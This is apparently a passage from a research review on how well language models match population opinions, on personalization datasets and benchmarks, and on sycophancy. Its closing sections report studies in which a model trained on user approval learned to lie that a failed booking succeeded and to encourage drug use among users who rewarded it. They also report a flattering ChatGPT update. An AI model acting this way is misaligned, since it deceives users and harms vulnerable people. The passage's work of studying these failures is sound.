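Small groups pose a problem for this kind of training because their survey percentages are noisy, and a model that fits them exactly learns the noise. Huang, Li and Shao (2025), in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, add a second phase to deal with it. The first phase fits each group's percentages with a KL loss. The second takes pairs of groups that differ in one attribute, such as rural and urban women of the same age, and estimates from all such pairs how the answers shift between them. It then applies the shift $T$ to one group's predicted distribution and trains the smaller group's prediction towards the result:

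$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_M(\cdot \mid g_2) \,\|\, T[P_M(\cdot \mid g_1)]\big)$$

In one test, Huang and colleagues gave the models a small sample of answers to a question and compared their predictions with the full survey. With Qwen3-32B, the method's average Wasserstein distance from the full survey was 0.103, compared with 0.119 for ordinary fine-tuning and 0.135 for the small sample alone. The method needed 53% to 69% fewer respondents for the same accuracy. Its advantage over ordinary fine-tuning was smaller on new questions for new populations, at 0.069 against 0.073. The method's second phase assumes that an attribute shifts opinion by the same amount regardless of a person's other attributes. This assumption fails if, for example, age divides one party's voters but not the other's.

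A developer who can't retrain the model can correct its output. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) used a regression to predict the true share for each option from the model's share, then rescaled the results to add up to 100%. If a model tends to give 60% to options that 25% of people choose, the regression lowers such shares on new questions. Agreement with real opinion rose by an average of 16.3 points on a 100-point scale, and one to ten example questions could be enough. But the average gain was only about 5 points for percentages the model stated, which were better to begin with, and agreement got worse for some groups. The same correction applies to every question, so it can reduce overconfidence but can't supply missing knowledge about a particular issue.

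### Training for variety in general

Like opinion surveys, requests for a story or a baby name have many good answers. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) collected more than 90 such tasks, including opinions, individual tastes and random draws from a known distribution. Each training example contains a task description followed by several outputs in random order, and only the outputs count towards the loss. The model has to predict the first output from the description alone, so it does best by spreading its probability over all plausible outputs. It can use earlier outputs to predict later ones, which teaches it to adjust to a particular person or source.

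The Spectrum Tuning paper tests three families of models on seven datasets not used in training. Ordinary instruction-tuned models matched the target distributions worse than their base models in 20 of the 21 comparisons. Spectrum-tuned models did better than their base models in 10, worse in one and about equally well in the rest. They also put over 90% of their probability on valid answers, compared with about 50% for base models. However, they are generally worse than instruction-tuned models at standard tasks with one right answer.

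Training for the right spread can have other side effects. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained Llama 3.2 1B on OpinionQA, which reduced the average distance from 0.22 to 0.13 on unseen questions. Training on one topic nearly always helped on others, especially related ones, such as politics and trust in institutions. But the model became less accurate on a general knowledge test. A second version, trained on short answers from the game show *Family Feud*, improved on that test but broke off about a third of its stories early and told jokes without punchlines. Larger models may be less affected.

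### Covering several views in one answer

*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, a 2024 paper, argues that much of the apparent loss of variety after alignment is harmless. Aligned models leave out irrelevant material and write longer answers, which combine information that the base model would have spread across several answers. Overton training deliberately strengthens this tendency by rewarding a single answer for covering many reasonable views.

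The reinforcement learning method in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* has the model list its perspectives and then summarise them for the reader. A similarity model pairs each listed perspective with at most one reference perspective, and the reward is

$$R = \alpha_1 \cdot \frac{\text{reference views matched}}{\text{reference views}} + \alpha_2 \cdot \frac{\text{distinct views listed}}{\text{views listed}} + \text{a small bonus for format}$$

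where $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are constants. If there are five reference views and the model lists four, two of which say the same thing, the fractions are at most 3/5 and 3/4. The second fraction stops the model from padding its list with paraphrases.

After this training, a model with 3 billion parameters scored 46.7 out of 100 on a test of whether its answers implied the reference views. The original model scored 27.2, even when the prompt asked for several perspectives. However, a language model wrote most of the reference views and people only reviewed them, so a high score doesn't show that members of the public would recognise their own opinions in the answers.

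In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 1,208 people in the US rate how well answers from eight models represented their own view on 60 questions. They grouped the participants by opinion and calculated the share of groups that each answer represented well enough. The models' average scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.41, where 1 would mean that every group felt represented.

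A model can easily inflate its coverage by listing every position it can generate. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend also measuring validity, the share of listed views that people hold. If people hold five views and an answer lists eight, including four of those five, its coverage is 80% but its validity is 50%.

### Which opinions, and for whom?

A model can match a population's overall opinions and still be very wrong about the people in it. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, 80% of one group and 20% of another, equally large group choose option A. A model that reverses the two groups still gets the overall 50–50 split right, though its total variation distance from the true answers is 0.6 for each group. The survey date also matters. The Pew answers that Grief-Albert and colleagues used are from 2019, and opinions about the economy may have changed since then.

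Surveys also differ from conversations because respondents choose from options that someone else wrote, while users ask open questions and read whole paragraphs. Jo saw no clear change in the model's ordinary replies after training on OpinionQA, so a developer could greatly improve a survey score without changing what users read. Newer tests use free text. For example, *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) compares models' open-ended writing with individual human responses to find what the models leave out.

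A model shouldn't assert a false or harmful view in conversation just because some people hold it, whether the view is common or rare. But omitting a legitimate minority view is also a mistake, and it is hard to notice because it barely affects the usual measures. If people choose three answers 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, and a model chooses them 70%, 30% and 0% of the time, the total variation distance is only 0.1.

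Even a model whose answers perfectly match the range of opinion in a population may be of little use to the person asking. Two neighbours who ask whether their city should expand car-free streets could get opposite recommendations, and neither would learn that residents disagree. Hearing the main arguments and roughly how many people hold each view would help them more. Current models are better suited to that. When Claude Opus 4.6 estimated how people answered the Pew questions about the economy, the total variation distance between its estimates and the real answers was 0.14, about half the distance for an even split.

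## Datasets, benchmarks and what tests with real people show

Researchers can check a model against a population with a public survey, but no survey records which chatbot answers a particular person would choose. Testing personalization takes many choices from the same person, and these are slow and expensive to collect, so many researchers simulate people with language models or reward models instead. A method that works for simulated users may not work for real ones.

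### Four datasets

Tests of LoRe, P-DPO and several other methods used data from real people in the PRISM dataset. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues collected it in late 2023 and describe it in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). Most participants held six conversations: two on any topic, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something people around them disagreed on. They wrote the opening messages themselves, and up to four of 21 language models answered. Participants rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100, and continued with the model they had rated highest. They also completed a survey about themselves and described how an AI model should behave.

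The models had instructions to answer in 50 words or fewer, so the ratings provide little evidence about what people want from long answers. All participants spoke English, and the sample leans towards white, Western and educated people. Since participants wrote their own messages, each set of answers has ratings from only one person. Two people's ratings may therefore follow different patterns because they discussed different topics.

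Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024) built *PersonalLLM* from 10,402 open-ended prompts, each with eight answers from strong models of the time. Its simulated users are random mixtures of ten reward models, and Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on them. These users disagree a lot. In populations of 1,000, the most popular answer won a majority on only about half of the prompts. When a reward model instead scored answers on behalf of 500 written personas, the figure was about 90%. The simulated population's opinions on OpinionQA were also fairly close to those of the US public, with a score of 0.839. But a population can match the public overall even if none of its members is realistic, and Zollo and colleagues don't claim that their users behave like people.

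The users in *PERSONA*, by Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024), are fictional characters. The researchers sampled records from a US census survey and used GPT-4 and statistical procedures to add personality, values and habits. GPT-4 answered a question from PRISM without knowing the character, then rewrote the answer to suit the character. The researchers labelled the rewritten answer as the one the character prefers. When GPT-4 played the character, it agreed with this label 96% of the time.

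As a check, 80 people imitated 20 of the characters, and their choices agreed well with GPT-4's (Cohen's kappa was mostly between 0.6 and 0.8, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). People and GPT-4 thus interpret a written profile in similar ways, but someone who really fits the profile might choose differently. Many researchers pay little attention to such gaps. *Whose Personae?* (2025) reviews 63 studies that used synthetic personas, and only 35% of them discussed whether the personas were representative.

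*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduced Community Alignment, a dataset with more people than PRISM and more choices from each person. Two-thirds of its comparisons are in languages other than English. For 2,582 of its prompts, at least ten people judged the same answers, so researchers can separate differences in taste from differences in topic.

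| Dataset | Who made the choices | People | Data per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Real people born in 75 countries | 1,500 | 19 comparisons (median) |
| PersonalLLM | Random mixtures of ten reward models | Any number | Scores for every answer to 10,402 prompts |
| PERSONA | GPT-4 playing fictional Americans | 1,586 | 200 comparisons |
| Community Alignment | Real people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India | 3,603 | 67 comparisons (median) |

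The choice of dataset also determines how much a personalized method can gain. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe the room for personalization as the gap between a pooled model's accuracy and the consistency of people's own choices. Each of the five most active workers who compared Reddit summaries agreed with the majority 81% to 87% of the time. Dong and colleagues think people's consistency is unlikely to exceed 90%, which leaves only a few points to gain. In their PersonalLLM data, the users are simulated and perfectly consistent, and individual users agreed with the majority between 33% and 93% of the time. A method can therefore show large gains on PersonalLLM and almost none on real people's choices between summaries.

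### Candidate answers that are too alike

Preference data can reveal a preference only if the candidate answers differ on it. Suppose several people tell a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some would want comfort that draws on their faith, and others would want secular advice. If all four candidate answers are secular, people's choices can't reveal this difference.

Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people, with representative samples from five countries, about answers to everyday requests. For each request, the researchers had selected answers that expressed different values. Most of these answers varied along one of two dimensions from research on the World Values Survey, either from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, or from economic and physical security to individual self-expression. In every country, people's choices covered all four combinations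 of these values. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same requests in English. Nearly all the models' answers were secular and favoured self-expression, and they matched the preferences of only 41% of people.

Drawing more answers independently from the same model helps little. If a model writes a traditional answer 4% of the time, four independent attempts will include at least one only 15% of the time, which was the average across the models. For answers that emphasised security, the average was 30%. The remedy is negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. The researchers did this by asking one model to write four answers together that represented diverse values. This raised the two rates to 60% and 53%, although the request didn't name any particular values.

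To test whether this helps training, they trained models on three versions of PRISM, with a GPT-4o judge choosing the answers that best fitted a given value. Training barely changed the models' values when it used ordinary answers from one model or PRISM's original answers from 21 models. With the more varied answers, the fine-tuned models beat the untuned ones in about 70% to 90% of comparisons. The same judge chose the training answers and evaluated the results, so the experiment shows what a method could learn from the data, but not whether people would prefer the trained models.

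The remedy, negatively correlated sampling, may also have a drawback. It is designed to produce answers very different from those the starting model tends to write, and Gölz and colleagues' worst case for RLHF arises when people compare such answers. Community Alignment partly avoids this by including one ordinary Llama answer in the first set that people see in each conversation.

### What the common measures capture

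Most researchers report accuracy on held-out choices, as in LoRe's tests. When the participants are real people, this checks predictions against real decisions, but figures from different experiments are hard to compare. On PRISM, Bose and colleagues reported 62.5% for a pooled reward model, while *PEBS* (2026) reports 64.0% for a larger one, tested on people absent from its training. Difficulty also depends on which comparisons researchers keep. Ryan and colleagues selected a harder subset of Chatbot Arena and PRISM for SynthesizeMe. On that subset, *P-GenRM* (2026) reports 65.2% accuracy for the method it describes, with every group of users weighted equally, the highest among the methods it compares.

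Accuracy on existing answers doesn't show whether a system can write better ones. Scoring the new answers with the reward model that guided the policy is circular, because any flaw in the reward model affects both the answers and their scores.

An independent language model avoids this circularity but may still misjudge what a person wants. For *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) collected 1,101 human judgments of answers that used facts about the user. People judged the personalized answers no better than generic ones, while language-model judges widely rated them as better. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) tested four judges on personalized research reports. Even with six examples and the same context as the users, the judges predicted users' satisfaction no better than always guessing the most common response.

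If the user has already written the desired text, a researcher can compare the model's version with it. ROUGE-1 measures the overlap in single words. For example, if a scientist's title is "Learning rewards from few choices" and the model writes "Learning preferences from few choices", four of the five words match and the score is 80 out of 100. This requires no judge, but a good title in different words scores badly. The measure suits tasks where the model writes as the user would, so it is less useful for most chatbot answers, which are written for the user to read.

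A high score might not come from personalization. *Less Is Personal* (2026) tested this by replacing each user's profile with a similar one from somebody else. The quality index fell only from 100.0 to 99.1. A more sensitive measure, the increase in the probability of the reference text, fell from 0.041 to 0.024 per token. Much of the benefit therefore came from information that would have helped with anyone's request.

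Human ratings are the most direct measure of whether people like the answers, but an average can hide opposite effects. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), answers based on a user's profile won 62.8% of comparisons for users with an expressive feedback style and 38.1% for those classed as light responders. The apparent benefit also depended on whether the evaluator knew the user.

### When both answers are good

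Reward models can predict many choices by recognising which answer is more accurate or complete. To test personal fit separately, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) built *Personalized RewardBench* from 2,830 questions, each from a different user and paired with a list of points that the user wanted an answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covered these points and another that avoided them.

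Human annotators then scored every answer from 1 to 5. For personal fit, the preferred answers averaged 4.8 to 4.9, depending on the subject, and the others averaged 1.4 to 1.5. The gap in helpfulness was smaller, with averages of 4.9 to 5.0 for the preferred answers and 4.3 to 4.6 for the others, but a judge could still improve its accuracy somewhat by choosing the more helpful answer.

The most accurate model was Gemini 3 Flash itself, at 72.4% to 75.9% depending on the subject. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were between 65% and 74% accurate. The models received only the question and the two answers, so these figures don't measure how well they use personal information. Ma and colleagues attribute the better-than-chance results to an overlap between what these users wanted and what people want in general.

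Users' histories were excluded because adding them lowered accuracy. The judge models struggled to work out what a user's past questions implied about the current one. When a separate model first turned the history into a list of likely criteria, accuracy recovered and often rose above the original level. With the user's true criteria, accuracy was nearly perfect. The judges can therefore apply criteria they are given, but they have difficulty inferring what the user wants.

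The benchmark has only one question per user, so it is a poor test of methods such as VPL and PAL, which learn from several choices by the same person. Adapted versions of VPL reached 58% to 67%, and PAL stayed close to 50%.

Ma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model's accuracy on the benchmark predicts how useful it is in practice. They used six reward models to select the best of 16 answers and to train a small policy by reinforcement learning. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and the quality of the resulting answers was 0.26 for selection and 0.37 for training. Both correlations were higher than those for earlier benchmarks, and Ma and colleagues call their benchmark a faithful predictor. But with only six models, correlations of this size could easily arise by chance.

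### Ranking answers and writing them

Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined the same link for personalized methods in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*. They considered training a policy for each user too expensive, so they used reward-guided decoding, in which a reward model adjusts the policy's choice of each token.

They measured two kinds of accuracy on people absent from the main training. Reward accuracy is how often the reward model scores the preferred answer above the other one. Policy accuracy is how often the preferred answer wins under the score that guides the writing, which combines the reward with the policy's own probabilities. To compare how the two measures rank the methods, they used Kendall's tau:

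$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

Here $C$ is the number of pairs of methods that both measures put in the same order, and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders. On Reddit summaries, $\tau$ was between 0.08 and 0.31 for policies of different sizes. If there are no ties, the measures gave the same order for only 54% to 66% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

The policies' own probabilities favoured the preferred summary 62% to 65% of the time. Guidance from LoRe raised this to 81%, but the other personalized reward models that could guide the policies made them less accurate than they were with no reward model.

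On PRISM, the pooled reward model had the highest reward accuracy:

| Reward model | Reward accuracy | Policy accuracy, 7-billion-parameter policy |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 77.9% | 64.5% |
| PReF | 74.3% | 59.2% |
| VPL | 68.4% | 63.8% |
| LoRe | 66.0% | 57.6% |

These figures come from a subset of the test data, and each reward accuracy has a reported spread of 2 to 5 points, so the pooled model's lead over PReF is uncertain. The pooled model also came first on the full test set.

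Bose and colleagues claimed that LoRe beat a pooled model on PRISM, but their released code showed no such gain. Rezk and colleagues' reimplementation was 55.59% accurate and the original code 55.55%, so a mistake in the reimplementation is unlikely to explain the missing gain. An earlier rerun by Lee and colleagues also found no advantage. LoRe may work better on Reddit summaries because each new person there supplied 100 choices, compared with about 15 on PRISM.

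To test the writing itself, Rezk and colleagues created Pref-LaMP, in which a model reads the abstract of a scientific paper and writes a title. The preferred answer in each comparison is the author's own title, and the rejected one is the title of a similar paper by someone else. They scored the generated titles by ROUGE-1 overlap with the author's:

| Method | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
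|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance or examples | 40.3 | 43.8 | 44.9 | 45.5 |
| Guided by a pooled reward model | 41.4 | 45.5 | 45.1 | 46.0 |
| Guided by LoRe | 41.4 | 45.5 | 45.1 | 46.0 |
| Retrieved examples in the prompt | 40.0 | 44.0 | 46.8 | 48.9 |

The pooled reward model was 85.0% accurate on Pref-LaMP's comparisons and LoRe only 65.6%, yet the titles written under their guidance scored the same at every policy size, which suggests that the policy wrote almost the same titles with either one. Retrieved examples led to slightly worse titles than no examples for the smallest policy but clearly the best titles for the two largest, probably because larger policies can learn more from their prompts. The reward models had only 0.5 billion parameters throughout, so a larger one might have guided the large policies better.

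Pref-LaMP also shows that evaluating outputs with the same reward model that guided them is misleading. With the largest policy, the pooled reward model scored its guided titles above the unguided ones 99.9% of the time, although their ROUGE-1 score was only half a point higher. GenARM, a reward model designed to score unfinished text, scored its guided titles higher 99.8% of the time, but they overlapped slightly less with the authors' titles than the unguided ones did.

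This is strong evidence against choosing a reward model for guided decoding by its accuracy alone, but weaker evidence about personal taste. Because the rejected title belongs to a different paper, a reward model can often reject it for not fitting the abstract, without using any information about the author. The retrieved examples may also have helped by showing what titles in the field look like, whoever wrote them.

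### PRISM-X: 530 people and four blinded models

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues put the question to real users. In September 2025, almost two years after the original study, 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries returned to compare four models without knowing which was which:

- The base model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with no further training.
- The pooled model was the base model after DPO training on everyone's PRISM choices.
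- The personal model was the base model after P-DPO training, which learned an embedding for each participant from their earlier choices.
- The prompted model had information about the participant in its prompt. Some participants got a version with only their demographic details, and others got one that added a profile written by GPT-4o from their earlier conversations and choices. It ran on a Llama model with either 8 or 70 billion parameters.

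Participants discussed a subject of their choice, their values, a controversy and their emotional wellbeing. For each topic, they wrote one message, picked their favourite of four models' answers, and then talked to all four side by side for at least two minutes before rating them.

| Model | First choices | Average rating, compared with the base model (100-point scale) | Weekly price people would pay, compared with the base model |
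|---|---|---|---|
| Personal fine-tuning | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled fine-tuning | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Base | 22.0% | – | – |
| Prompting | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

Training on PRISM, with or without personalization, produced most of the improvement. The personal model's ratings were 1.5 points higher than the pooled model's, and its lead in first choices was just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. Of the first choices that went to either the personal or the base model, 59% went to the personal one, but its share against the pooled model was 53%. A study without the pooled model would therefore have made personalization look much more effective. Shenfeld and colleagues' test of PReF with volunteers had no comparison with a pooled model.

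Answer length explains part of the pattern. First answers averaged about 355 characters for the fine-tuned models, 306 for the base model and 262 for the prompted one, and each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of being chosen by 1.57. At that rate, the length gap between the fine-tuned and prompted models would multiply the odds by about 1.5, while the personal model received 1.8 times as many first choices as the prompted one. After adjusting for length, the personal model still did better than the base model. The pooled model's lead shrank more than the personal model's, and the prompted model's disadvantage in choices and rankings was no longer significant.

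Fine-tuning also changed how the models treated people. GPT-5.4 graded the conversations on scales from 1 to 10, with no information about long-term effects on the participants. The fine-tuned models scored 0.50 points higher for sycophancy, 0.63 higher for relationship-seeking (acting like a friend instead of a tool) and 0.46 higher for specificity. With length held constant, an extra point of specificity was associated with a rating 4.9 points higher, compared with 2.3 for sycophancy and 1.1 for relationship-seeking. Training on short-term preferences therefore strengthened traits that people reward at the time, including some that may not serve them well later.

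Participants' stated preferences also differed from their behavior. They gave their highest rating to the model they spoke to first, or wrote the most to, in only about 30% to 39% of cases. But 92% agreed that the description they had written in 2023 still reflected what they wanted from an AI model. Participants were more comfortable with systems that learn from explicit ratings or stated preferences than with ones that infer their tastes from demographics or psychological traits.

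### How well simulated users stand in for real ones

Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, based on the participant's demographic details and written statements. GPT-4o ranked the models after reading the participant's real conversations in one version and after holding its own conversations in the other. To estimate how well any simulator could do, the researchers checked how often participants' ratings agreed with the rankings they gave in the same session.

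| Source of the ranking | Picked the participant's favourite model | Average Kendall's tau with the participant's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25% | 0 |
| GPT-4o, after its own conversations | 32.3% | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o, after reading the participant's conversations | 40.1% | 0.22 |
| The participant's own ratings | 68.8% | 0.57 |

Across the whole group, GPT-4o's estimates of each model's popularity correlated at 0.98 or higher with the real figures. Errors about individuals largely cancel out in an average, so a simulator can rank methods well without accurately predicting what any one person wants. But the version given the real conversations ranked the pooled model above the personal one, reversing the comparison that matters most for personalization.

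The simulated users had their own biases. After conversing as a user, GPT-4o ranked the model in the first position best 44.9% of the time and the one in the last position 7.2%, whereas people slightly preferred the last position. It chose safe subjects such as remote work and universal basic income, while real participants also raised abortion, immigration and recent news. It flattered the models more than real participants did and wrote in a more polished style. When a real participant became more sycophantic, the model tended to do the same in its next turn, but with simulated users the model became less sycophantic. A developer who tests only with simulated users could miss this escalation.

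*How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (2026) cites a comparison of 45 models in which even the strong ones did not simulate groups of people reliably, so the problem isn't limited to GPT-4o, which is an old model. Simulators trained on human behaviour may do better than GPT-4o.

### Why prompting won in one study and lost in the other

Rezk and colleagues recommend putting examples in the prompt, while in PRISM-X the prompted model came last. The two studies tested different things:

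| | Rezk and colleagues | Kirk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Write the title an author would write | Hold a conversation the participant likes |
| Context in the prompt | Retrieved examples of the task | Demographic details, with or without a written profile |
| Main alternative | Reward-guided decoding | A fine-tuned policy |
| Policies | Qwen2.5, up to 7 billion parameters | Llama, 8 or 70 billion parameters |
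| Outcome | Word overlap | People's choices and ratings |

The kind of context probably matters most. An example gives the model something exact to imitate, whereas with a profile the model has to infer how an answer for, say, a retired teacher should differ. Ryan and colleagues' results with SynthesizeMe are consistent with this, since past choices helped their largest judge more than a written persona did. Neither study compares retrieved examples with a well-trained personal policy of the same size. Rezk and colleagues included P-DPO, but they list the same score for it at every size, apparently from the smallest policy.

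Pref-LaMP can show whether a method brings a model closer to text a person has written. It doesn't test whether people would enjoy talking to that model, or how a fine-tuned policy would compare with in-context examples in conversation. PRISM-X can show which of four models people prefer after a short conversation. It doesn't settle whether memory in a leading assistant helps, because Kirk and colleagues used small open models and didn't optimise the prompts. They expect prompting to work better in the strongest models.

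Short tests also miss changes that develop with use. For *Tailored to you*, researchers at Google DeepMind had 992 people ask a model for advice every day for five days. Some used a model that drew on their earlier conversations, some used one that drew on a survey about them, and some used one with no personalization. Several changes over the five days came mainly from repeated use, so a study without the unpersonalized group could have wrongly credited them to personalization. But people with personalized models differed from the others in how they sought advice and shared information.

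## Sycophancy and the narrowing of views

The fine-tuned models that people preferred in PRISM-X were also more sycophantic than the base model. An assistant that knows what a user believes can please them by agreeing, or by leaving out options and arguments they seem unlikely to favor. Either can be mistaken for good personalization, because the user may well like the answer.

### When agreement is warranted

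Suppose the nurse tells her assistant that night shifts exhaust her, that she likes short emails, and that antibiotics cure colds. The assistant should acknowledge the exhaustion, keep her emails short and correct the claim about antibiotics. A test that counted all agreement as sycophancy would penalise it for acknowledging her exhaustion.

*Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) defines sycophancy as excessive or uncritical validation of a user's facts, judgments or feelings. It contrasts this with empathy, which involves understanding what someone thinks and feels. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, measures only inappropriate agreement, which means validating a claim, preference or self-assessment that calls for correction, qualification or resistance.

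The grader is a language model that labels the user's claim, for example as valid, invalid, contested or a personal experience that nobody else can check, and rates the reply from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). A reply counts as inappropriate agreement if it fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting. The grader matched the human majority on 92% of 299 examples and experts' agreed labels on 93% of another 99.

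### Preference data

A common explanation for sycophancy is that people reward it when they compare answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked this in three public datasets by grading the preferred and rejected answers wherever the user had made a claim:

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap (more minus less) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 points |
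| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 points |

Some of this preference is for warranted agreement. When the user's factual claim was valid, the gap was 14.5 points in HH-RLHF and 14.2 in Chatbot Arena. When the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but only 3.4 in HH-RLHF, and people in Community Alignment slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. The preference therefore seems to depend heavily on who makes the choices and what they think they are judging.

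These small gaps weaken the idea that people generally reward flattery, but they don't prove that the effect on a trained model is small. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won 59% of comparisons in Chatbot Arena. Training can magnify such a lead, as it can with answer length. Under the same assumptions, the best policy would give the agreeable answer 97% of the time if the two answers differed in no other way. Real answers differ in many other ways, and the Meta team didn't train a model on these labels to measure the effect.

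### The training objective

Sycophancy can also come from the instructions given to a language model that judges answers during training. The Meta team picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. They had Claude Opus write two grading rubrics for each value, one emphasising the value and the other its opposite. The request didn't mention sycophancy, but the social harmony rubric included an instruction to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

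They then trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B by reinforcement learning, each with a different rubric. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% under the rubrics that emphasised a value, 36.9% under their opposites and 37.9% under a neutral rubric. Agreement was higher under the emphasising rubric than under its opposite for all 20 values, and the difference grew throughout training, from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to 2.95 at step 1,000. With 20 randomly chosen values, the difference was positive for some and negative for others. The result shows that a well-meant rubric can increase sycophancy, but the experiment doesn't measure how often this happens in commercial training.

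### Personal context at the time of answering

The team had tested the rubric-trained models on SycoDrift, its own set of 3,298 messages designed to tempt a model into agreeing with a particular fictional user from PersonaMem-v2. In the third experiment, they gave SycoDrift messages to 14 models, with different text in front of each message:

| Text before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement |
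|---|---|
| One-paragraph profile of the user | +6.97 points |
| The profile, then 32,000 tokens of the user's conversations | +3.53 points |
| The profile, then 32,000 tokens about science, mathematics and coding | +2.42 points |
| Conversations containing personal details, without a profile | +1.70 to +2.55 points |
| Science, mathematics and coding only | −1.45 points |

A profile that matched the user raised the rate of agreement in every model, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). Somebody else's profile made little difference, so the effect depends on the profile fitting the user. Somebody else's conversations did increase agreement, however, which suggests that personal conversation has some effect even when it isn't the user's own. High stakes did not change the average effect.

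The user's attitude mattered more than the profile. Without any personal context, models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% from users who seemed open to it. Because the profiles were complete and accurate and the messages were meant to provoke agreement, the 7-point difference measures how sensitive models are and is not a forecast for ordinary use.

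*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) used context from real people. For two weeks, 38 US students asked a chatbot their everyday questions, averaging 90 each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, with and without each student's context. The conflicts came from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the person asking to be in the wrong, so an answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person was at fault in any way.

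| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with the student's conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

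GPT 5.1 did not become more sycophantic when given personal context, although it still found no fault in 41% of cases. The memory profiles came with an instruction to personalize, which may explain some of the large increases. Unrelated synthetic conversations also raised the rate by 5 to 15 points for three models, so part of the effect of long context has nothing to do with the user. The Llama figures are less reliable because Jain and colleagues discarded 38% of the students' conversations after the model responded with gibberish.

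They also tested whether explanations of political topics moved towards the students' views. Context alone didn't significantly change how closely students thought the explanations matched their views. But students rated the match a quarter to half a point higher on a four-point scale when a model could infer their politics very accurately than when it couldn't infer them at all.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, report much larger effects across 13 models. When they changed a user's profile to favour the opposite option, 94.8% of answers switched sides. Much of the difference in size is probably because their main sycophancy score counts any shift towards the user's preference, whereas the Meta study counts only failures to challenge a claim that needs correcting.

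### Learning to win approval

Training on users' approval can turn a mild tendency to agree into a feedback loop. A person approves of agreeable answers slightly more often, and training makes them more common. Soon the person sees little else, so their later ratings can't show whether they would have valued being challenged. They may also come to expect agreement and give lower ratings to an assistant that corrects them. The approval score rises whether the answers have improved or the person's standards have changed.

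*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) simulated an early part of this loop by repeatedly training Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by language models. In one setting, the model tried to book tickets with a tool that failed, and the user couldn't see the failure. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

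In another setting, users talked about problems such as drug use, and some gave a thumbs-up when the model encouraged the behaviour. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognise them from their background and encourage them, while giving the others appropriate advice. Standard sycophancy tests didn't detect the change. Using a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data helped in some settings, but in the booking task the first model learned to talk users out of travelling instead of lying to them. The experiment shows what the incentive can produce in a small, older model, but it is weak evidence of how real users rate answers.

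A few months later, ratings from real users contributed to a failure in ChatGPT. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

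The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Before the release, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But automated tests looked good, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and no test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI also reported that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad increase.

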